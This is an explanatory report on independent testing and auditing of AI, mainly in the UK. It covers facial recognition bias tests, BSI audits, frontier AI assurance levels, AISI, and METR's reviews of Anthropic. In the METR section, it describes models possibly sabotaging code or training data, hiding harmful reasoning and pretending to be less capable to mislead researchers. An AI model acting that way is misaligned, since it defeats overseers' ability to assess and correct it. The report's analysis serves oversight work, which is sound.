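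The Home Office and the council refused to reveal the threshold in use, but the Home Office said that at the police's setting the software would find a true match in more than 99% of searches. In NPL's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office therefore seems to understate the bias when it says that it affects "a limited set of circumstances".

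The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025, about 21 months after it received the first findings. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. NPL's independence made its measurements more credible but did not speed up their disclosure to the regulator.

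The Home Office's main defence was that people check every match. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review the results, and police must look for other evidence before acting. NPL could not say whether these checks work, because its test covered only the software. Police documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match.

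The police inspectorate later examined how officers used the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of press coverage, the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some did too little checking before acting on potential matches, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors did not run a controlled test, so their findings do not give an error rate for human review, but they cast doubt on whether that review fully corrects the bias.

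### A perfect score for the replacement

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. It chose the software partly on its performance in the department's own tests, and then NPL tested it on the same photographs. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and produced no false matches at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec, so their thresholds are not comparable.

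In November, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that police forces could start using the new software in 2027, and described it as proven to be "without bias". It also promised to require independent bias testing of police technology.

A test of this size cannot prove that the software is "without bias". The volunteers included 60 Black women. If each woman counts as one trial, 60 trials without a false match give an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of Black women for whom the software would produce one. NPL also identified the error-free range from this test's scores, so the absence of errors within it is partly a result of how the range was chosen. A stricter test would fix the threshold first and then try it on new people.

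There is still good evidence that the new software is fairer. When NPL lowered the threshold until 5% of searches produced a false match, the significant differences it reported were between age groups, with false match rates ranging from 2.8% for people over 41 to 8.2% for people in their twenties. It reported no large ethnic gap like the one it had found in Cognitec's software. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office says it will use NPL's results and other evidence to recommend a threshold, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use. Monitoring should be more informative than another test on the same 401 people, provided someone records which matches turn out to be wrong.

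NPL's definition of fairness is also easier to meet in a small test. NPL considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and the fewer people a laboratory tests, the larger a difference can be without becoming significant. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.85, for example, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but NPL judged the variation too small to assess as significant.

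The same caution applies to live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises NPL's test of Corsight's software with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 photographs. NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it considered for police use, 55 and 63. A police force using the third threshold, 50, could not rely on that finding.

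### BSI's testing service

Most companies that want an outside test can't use a national laboratory. BSI sells an alternative called algorithm auditing and dataset testing. According to AI Magazine (2024), BSI developed the service with Citadel AI, which makes auditing software.

The client gives BSI a model, a dataset and the performance figures it wants checked, as Roberts (2025) explained to potential customers in *AI Algorithmic Auditing and Dataset Testing (AA&DT) for the Medical Imaging Industry*. BSI then examines the quality of the data and the model's performance, robustness and fairness, and writes reports. If the figures prove correct, BSI gives the client a letter confirming them, according to BSI's *Algorithm auditing and dataset testing*.

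BSI bases the service on measures defined in AI standards. International standards and technical reports now exist for all four areas: the ISO/IEC 5259 series for data quality, ISO/IEC TS 4213 for the performance of systems that sort things into classes, the ISO/IEC 24029 series for the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TR 24027 for bias. They help testers calculate a measure in the same way, but they generally do not set a pass mark, so a tester cannot learn from TS 4213 whether 92% is good enough for a cancer scan.

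The letter can show whether a company's figures are accurate. Suppose Pennine claims that its ranking agrees with expert recruiters 92% of the time on 2,000 applications. BSI could rerun the model, recalculate the figure and look for duplicates or errors in the data. But if Pennine had collected all 2,000 applications from office jobs in Leeds, the figure could be correct and the hospital trust would still learn little from it about nurses. BSI's check of data quality might reveal this, but the trust would need to read the full report to find out. The trust should also ask who chose the measures, because a company is unlikely to choose ones on which it does badly.

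Corsight was the first company to complete BSI's evaluation of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Algorithm Auditing & Dataset Testing*. NPL has also examined Corsight's technology. The results would be easier to compare if NPL and BSI had used the same version, photographs and thresholds.

### What measurement science adds

Laboratories that measure physical quantities solved many of these problems long ago. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), argues that measurement institutes should have a leading role in building confidence in AI. NPL is itself such an institute and has an interest in that conclusion, but the methods it wants to bring to AI have a good record elsewhere.

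Tests of AI behaviour lack the traceability of physical measurements. A shopkeeper can trust her scales because someone checked them against a reference weight, which a laboratory had checked against a better one, and so on up to a national standard. There is no equivalent of the kilogram for fairness or harmful advice. The nearest substitute is a reference dataset that many testers share. NPL has used data from the Metropolitan Police's volunteers as a shared reference for testing software from four companies. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) covers the first product tested, NEC's NeoFace. Unlike a reference weight, which keeps its value for decades, a dataset becomes less useful as cameras change, and worthless if developers train their models on it.

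A laboratory can also give a full account of uncertainty. NPL's standard errors mainly describe how the results might have differed with other volunteers. Tests of a chatbot have more sources of error, such as the wording of the questions, randomness in the answers and disagreement between graders. A laboratory can estimate each one separately and combine them. If the choice of questions contributes an uncertainty of three percentage points and the graders contribute four, and the two are independent, the total is the square root of 3² + 4², or five points. Reporting only the three points from the choice of questions would understate the uncertainty.

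Laboratories also test each other by measuring the same thing and comparing results. If one laboratory gives a chatbot's accuracy as 92% and another as 85%, each with a margin of three points, the gap is too large to be chance, and at least one of them has missed something. Essex Police did something similar with its live facial recognition software. The force had paused its use after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The University of Cambridge and NPL then tested the software separately, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). In a proper comparison, both laboratories would need to follow the same procedure, because otherwise their results could differ simply because their methods did.

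### The Centre for AI Measurement

The government is paying NPL to develop such methods at its new Centre for AI Measurement. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reported the £10.5 million investment on 29 January. It is part of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* puts the whole fund at £11 million. On those figures, £0.5 million is left for other organisations with ideas for testing AI.

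The contract started on 1 April 2026. According to Find a Tender, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it to NPL without a competition on the grounds that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative. That is plausible for work on national measurement standards, but less obviously true of building testing tools, which many firms and universities also do.

The centre's remit covers how people test, validate and monitor AI systems, including methods for defining what a test measures, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. These definitions matter because two tests of "robustness" can measure quite different things. The centre is also meant to help get assurance tools to market faster, and NPL mentions researchers who want to develop and pilot them.

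NPL has said more about the centre's aims than about its results, as is to be expected in its first year. All four facial recognition reports predate the start of the contract, so they demonstrate NPL's abilities but are not the centre's work. A useful early product would be a test that gives the same result, within a stated margin, when several laboratories run it on the same chatbot.

### Could UKAS accredit AI testing laboratories?

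UKAS accredits testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, a different standard from the ones it uses for certification bodies. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its methods are valid and it can estimate the uncertainty of its results. It must also monitor its performance by comparison with other laboratories where possible. Accreditation covers particular tests, as it does in food testing, so a laboratory could not be accredited for "AI" as a whole.

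As of December 2026, UKAS does not appear to have accredited any laboratory to test the behaviour of AI systems in general. A laboratory could be accredited for a narrow test of a product that contains AI, so a buyer who sees a UKAS mark on a test report should check which tests the accreditation covers. NPL says its facial recognition tests conform to ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, but this is NPL's own statement about its method, not accreditation for the test.

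Before UKAS could accredit AI testing widely, laboratories would need published methods for particular kinds of system and harm, which its assessors could check their work against. Laboratories would also need reference datasets that developers had not seen, funding to replace those datasets, and regular comparisons with each other. UKAS would have to find assessors who understood both statistics and AI, as it did for its management-system pilot. Because models change so fast, it would probably also have to rely heavily on flexible scopes, like those it can grant to food laboratories. Accreditation would then depend more on each laboratory's own judgement, in a field where few laboratories have a long record.

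Facial recognition is the most promising place to start. It has an international test standard, a measure that testers agree on, and answers that are clearly right or wrong, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, doctors may disagree about the right answer, and a laboratory would have to settle that before it could count errors.

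## Outside assessment of the companies building the most capable AI

Pennine's interview assistant runs on a language model that Pennine buys from a supplier. The hospital trust's laboratory can test how the model behaves inside Pennine Rank, but it can't see how the supplier trained the model, how well the supplier protects it from theft, or what other models they are developing. If the supplier is a frontier developer, these things affect many other customers and some people who have never used its products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an audit of a company like Pennine is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

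The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, and so have an interest in demand for such audits.

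### Four ways to misjudge a developer

An auditor who assesses a system correctly can still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

Even if an auditor finds a developer's best-known chatbot well controlled, the developer's other systems could be more dangerous. These probably include research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Models that only the developer's own staff use are especially easy to miss, because outsiders have no product to test.

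Configuration drift happens when the developer changes something around the model after the audit, such as by editing its system prompt, relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users' questions to another model. These changes can alter how the system behaves even if the audited model stays the same, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe, so an auditor who judges each part separately could be too lenient. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request made in a single conversation but help someone who splits the request into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. The auditor could also be too harsh, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

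The fourth error is to assume that a company with a secure product also has a secure laboratory. A developer may protect its public service with login checks and abuse monitoring but leave its training computers or stored weights more exposed. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. The Cathedral intrusion, which came through Anthropic's business software, also shows that a good result for one part of a company can be a poor guide to the rest.

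To avoid these errors, an auditor has to examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a developer could account for only 80% of its computing time, for example, the rest might reflect poor record-keeping or an undisclosed training run. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents, such as by finding out who wrote a risk assessment and whether that person had a reason to avoid delaying a release.

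Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer in general. They point out that the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may need an independent check. This narrower focus is more useful for the hospital trust, because a good report on the model's developer would not show whether Pennine Rank treats older nurses fairly. But an auditor who looked only at services would miss stolen weights and unreleased models, which are not problems with any particular service, so the trust needs both kinds of assessment.

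### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the company, so a high-level audit could show very convincingly that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access and scope | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
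|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems and wider company practices, with a partial view of the models' workings, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
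| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and company activities, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Possibly several million dollars a year |

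At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. She might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But she could not rule out abilities that take more skill to draw out, or systems the company had not mentioned.

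At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She reruns some of the company's tests, asks staff how they make decisions, and checks that the model she is testing is the one customers use. This should expose careless work and selective reporting of favourable results. It would probably miss problems in parts of the company she did not sample, or a long-running effort to conceal something.

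Detecting deliberate deception becomes a main aim at AAL-3. The auditor tracks the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. But when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still hesitate to rely on the result. AAL-4 is meant for that situation. The proposal borrows from arms control, and AAL-4 could be used to check whether American and Chinese developers are keeping to an agreement between their governments.

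Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect confidential information. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

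The levels would be more useful if someone verified auditors' claims to meet them. An auditor can describe her own work as AAL-2, and buyers have no register to consult. Brundage and colleagues want accredited organisations to carry out AAL-2 audits, but UKAS does not appear to offer accreditation for audits of this kind. Some audits may also fall between the levels. For example, an auditor might have deep access for only three weeks, or spend a year in a company that lets her see very little.

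### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR is an American non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count one of its reviews among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of either model acting on its own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in software or tampering with the data used to train its successors.

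Anthropic based its case on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then considered nine routes to a catastrophe and argued that the model added little risk through any of them.

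METR received the full report, including the parts Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. It also received a critical review by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic's staff answered some questions in writing and others in calls.

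METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument, mainly over hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that signs of a harmful plan would probably appear in the steps Opus 4 writes out before it answers. METR replied that a model might be able to act on a simple harmful tendency without writing anything down, so people who read its reasoning could miss it. METR still thought this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and what was known from earlier models.

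METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be less capable. Anthropic reasoned that people would give a weaker model less work and fewer permissions, and so fewer chances to cause harm. METR pointed out that a model with harmful goals might accept this to mislead researchers while it waited for a better opportunity.

Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than the change in totals shows. The drop is a good sign if Anthropic improved its evidence and arguments, as METR's account suggests, but readers can't fully check this without the earlier drafts.

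METR also compared the full report with the public version. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how those models differ. METR judged these cuts reasonable on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one. It also persuaded Anthropic to say more about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models.

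The review belongs at AAL-1 because METR examined Anthropic's own case, using evidence largely from Anthropic. METR had some evidence of its own, since it had already measured the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete. But if Anthropic had left out an unfavourable test result, METR might never have found out. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers had to rely on its judgement of answers that it had partly taken on trust.

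The conclusion also will not hold indefinitely, because it rested partly on Opus 4 being unable to work reliably for long, and that argument weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic has since written new risk reports, and METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of one about Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted text.

### What auditors need to see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four types of access. The first three are cumulative, and the fourth, "outside-the-box" access, covers material an auditor could not get by studying the finished model.

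| Type of access | What the auditor gets | A question it could help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs | Does the system give dangerous instructions when someone asks for them? |
| Grey-box | A partial view of how the system works, such as its written reasoning | Did the model show signs of recognising that it was in a test? |
| White-box | The model's weights, its design and all its internal activity | Does the model have an ability that its answers do not reveal? |
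| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions with few safeguards | Did the company follow its own rules before release? |

Testing a version of the model with few safeguards is important because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, for example, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is following its training. Only a lack of ability would offer any protection if someone later got past the safeguards.

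The internal documents could include incident reports, board minutes, records of computer use and the emails in which managers approved a release. An auditor would also want to interview the people involved. An email might show when a manager approved a release, but the auditor would probably have to ask staff whether they felt able to object.

Most outside evaluators get much less than this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that black-box access was typical, and that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some developers limited the number of questions so severely that thorough testing was difficult. Others updated the model during the evaluation, or switched to a weaker version when their computers were busy, without telling the evaluator. Companies often declined to rule out training on the evaluator's questions.

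Developers have some good reasons to refuse access. An auditor who learns how a company trains its models could leak valuable secrets, and rivals may worry about sharing an auditor for the same reason. A copy of the weights outside the company is another target for thieves, and a detailed account of the safeguards could help someone get around them. Privacy law also restricts access to some datasets, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which could affect a British auditor of an American company.

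A company may refuse access to protect a secret or to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for access to its next model would find that rule hard to follow.

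Other industries let outsiders examine secrets without taking copies away. Before a merger, for instance, a small team may study the other company's confidential files in a controlled environment and stay out of decisions where what they learned would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could similarly give auditors monitored laptops or have them work in its offices.

### Testing a model without seeing it

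A secure enclave may offer a technical solution when the developer wants to protect its weights and the evaluator wants to protect its questions. The questions may need protection because the developer could train on them or because they contain dangerous information.

An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. Before the test, the developer and the evaluator can each check that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

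AISI and Anthropic have tried this using PySyft, software from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse private data. They ran it in secure enclaves on NVIDIA H100 AI chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. The pilot is therefore some evidence that the idea works, but not that it would work for a full-sized frontier model.

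Even with a perfect enclave, an auditor would still need to confirm that the model inside was the one that customers use. The auditor would also learn nothing from the enclave about who had approved the model's release or how well the company protected other copies of the weights.

### The UK's map of access needs

In the UK, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium is meant to work out what information assurance firms need from developers. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published its map of these needs.

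The map of what each type of assessment requires could help ordinary firms most, since METR and AISI can negotiate with frontier developers directly. A laboratory testing Pennine Rank might need Pennine's training data, its system prompts and a record of recent changes. An auditor checking Pennine's release decisions could rely on documents and interviews. If these requirements were listed, the hospital trust could more easily put access terms in its contract, and Pennine would find it harder to call a normal request excessive.

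But Pennine can't hand over information it doesn't have. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that use other developers' AI rarely have the information they need from those developers to evaluate it in their own setting. If the consortium's map stops at Pennine, the laboratory still won't be able to find out when or how the supplier last changed its language model.

### What AISI tests, and on what terms

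AISI is the UK's main public source of expertise on frontier models. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its directors are de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). AISI tests whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons, how well their safeguards resist attack, and whether a model might act against its developer's wishes. It often tests models before release, when there is still time to fix a problem.

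Developers take part voluntarily. AISI has sometimes had more access than usual, and Brundage and colleagues cite its work with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as an example of deeper access. Pilots with government institutes have included access to models' written reasoning and internal documents.

The tests have led to some improvements. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety issues that developers then dealt with before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. This total is good evidence that the testing is useful, but it doesn't show buyers which models had the flaws, how serious they were or whether the developers fixed all of them.

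AISI also publishes broader findings, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At the end of November 2026 it published a letter in which its directors briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If so, even a thorough audit of a developer's current safeguards would offer little assurance about its future models.

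AISI does not certify AI models, and it does not accredit auditors or check them in the way that UKAS checks BSI. It is not a regulator either. A developer may truthfully say that AISI has tested its model, but this does not mean that the model has passed. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

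Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and that UKAS then accredit (in their word, "certify") the firms that meet them. This would make good use of AISI's experience, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit beyond research.

### The 17-day interruption

In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days.

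The interruption lasted 17 days, which is a long time when evaluators often have only a few weeks to test a model. A similar request could leave AISI with no time to test a model before release, even if the developer wanted to cooperate.

The committee lists the lack of a statutory power to demand access as a gap in the UK's framework. Such a power would help if a developer lost interest in cooperating. It might be less effective if the US government asked a developer to withhold access, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, and an American company could face conflicting demands from two governments.

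The government has continued to seek voluntary cooperation. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He has offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. The government has also put another £500 million into projects that include testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

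### Evaluators inside the company

In the same month as the White House request, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer do this. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

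Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to study that information and publish their conclusions. METR was the first to receive the new access, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

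According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and a place to work, and let them use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

That change was important, as a review from the same month shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have removed any part of their review or stopped its publication. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

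METR published its first results from the deeper access on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could no longer block publication, but it could remove confidential information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers make faster progress. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

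Anthropic therefore removed much more from the review it could not veto than from the one it could. This probably has more to do with access than with a change in Anthropic's attitude, since Jurkovic and colleagues had seen a single report, while the embedded team had seen extensive confidential data. Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusion more reliable but harder for others to check. That is a particular problem here because METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

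METR used its freedom to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have had little reason to publish that disagreement.

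The November work involved more access than the 2025 review, but it probably falls short of AAL-2. It concentrated on one subject and came out only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would spend months examining the company's practices more broadly.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not hold Anthropic to account. Gyges thought METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and quoted METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR.

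METR's published disagreement is some evidence against the worry about closeness, although METR still agreed with Anthropic on the main question. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because embedded evaluators are there at the developer's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so it might suffer politically if it ended the arrangement. That political pressure is still much weaker than a legal duty to let METR stay.

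Disputes over publication may well continue as more developers take part. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over releasing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. They also fear that developers will come to define independent evaluation, because it takes place on the developers' terms.

Other developers have disclosed less about how they work with outsiders. As of January 2026, London-based Google DeepMind often mentioned third-party assessments but did not name the assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues. Customers therefore can't ask the assessors what access they had or whether the company limited what they could publish.

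Naming the assessor is of limited use if the evidence is secret. UKAS can inspect BSI's confidential files, but no comparable body appears to oversee METR, so the evidence that Anthropic removed in November has had no second outside check.

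## How an independent verdict earns trust

Anthropic's customers cannot see the evidence METR used, and the hospital trust cannot see the nonconformities in Pennine's audit. Both must decide how much to rely on a conclusion they cannot check.

### What the seller knows

Pennine knows far better than the trust how often its software fails tests, which complaints it has investigated and whether its staff follow the release procedure. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what this imbalance can do to a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then have less reason to sell, so the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

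Pennine can tell the trust that its software is fair, but a careless competitor can say the same just as easily, so the statement doesn't help the trust choose between them. A promise in the contract is better evidence if Pennine has to pay when the promise proves false. But the contract may cap the payment, and an applicant who was wrongly denied an interview may never find out.

Passing an audit can give people a reason to trust a company because careless companies should find it harder to pass than careful ones. The fee doesn't help distinguish them, since both pay it.

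### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 60 of 100 companies are sound, meaning they control their AI as the standard requires, and 40 are weak. All 100 have an audit, and 95% of the sound companies pass. The value of a pass then depends mainly on how many weak companies also pass.

| Weak companies that pass | Sound companies among those that pass | Chance that a company is sound after a pass | Chance that it is sound after a fail |
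|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 (90%) | 57 of 93 | 61% | 43% |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 57 of 77 | 74% | 13% |
| 4 of 40 (10%) | 57 of 61 | 93% | 8% |

If *s* is the share of companies that are sound, *a* is their pass rate and *b* is the pass rate of weak companies, the chance that a company that passes is sound is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). Before the audit, the trust would have been 60% confident that a randomly chosen company was sound. If weak companies pass 90% of the time, a certificate raises that confidence by only about one percentage point.

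Passing more sound companies would hardly increase the trust's confidence. If weak companies pass half the time, raising the pass rate of sound companies from 95% to 100% increases that confidence from 74% to 75%. Cutting the pass rate of weak companies to 25% instead would increase it from 74% to 85%.

A fail would often be more informative than a pass, but buyers rarely hear about one. Audit findings are normally confidential, and a company with a major nonconformity usually gets time to correct it, as Pennine did. Nearly every company that persists might therefore eventually get a certificate.

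The certificate can still be useful. Suppose the auditors catch 20 of the 40 weak companies, and all 20 fix their problems. If all 100 companies end up with certificates, 80 of them are now sound, so the trust can be 80% confident in any one of them. But if the 20 companies only tidied up their paperwork, the figure is still 60%, the same as it would be without the audits. The follow-up visit, when the auditor checks whether Pennine's new approval step works, can therefore matter as much as the original finding.

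Buyers don't know the real pass rates and can't learn them by counting certificates. It would be better to have a second, more thorough team re-audit a random sample of newly certified companies. The share of serious problems that the first auditors missed would be a fairly direct measure of how far to trust the other certificates.

### When a company has no certificate

A company may lack a voluntary certificate because it failed an audit, is too small to afford an audit, is waiting for an auditor, or has customers who never asked for a certificate.

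The lack of a certificate is stronger evidence that a company is weak when certificates are common. Suppose that 5% of sound companies and 2% of weak ones apply, and that half of the weak applicants pass. A company without a certificate then has a 59% chance of being sound, almost the same as before. If 90% of sound companies and half of weak ones apply, the chance falls to 22%. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are only about a year old in the UK, so for now the trust should infer very little from a supplier's lack of one.

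A certificate's value also depends on which companies apply. If weak companies are more likely to apply than sound ones, perhaps because they need something to reassure customers, a certificate can be a bad sign. Suppose half of weak companies apply but only a quarter of sound ones do, and weak applicants still pass half the time. A certified company then has a 59% chance of being sound, slightly lower than the chance for a company chosen at random.

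*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) studied privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and dishonest sites had a lot to gain from looking respectable, so the seal probably attracted untrustworthy sites rather than making sites worse.

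### Business customers

A certificate can affect whether a business customer buys a product and how much it checks first. The hospital trust could accept Pennine's certificate instead of a long questionnaire about management, and spend the time saved testing the software with nursing applications.

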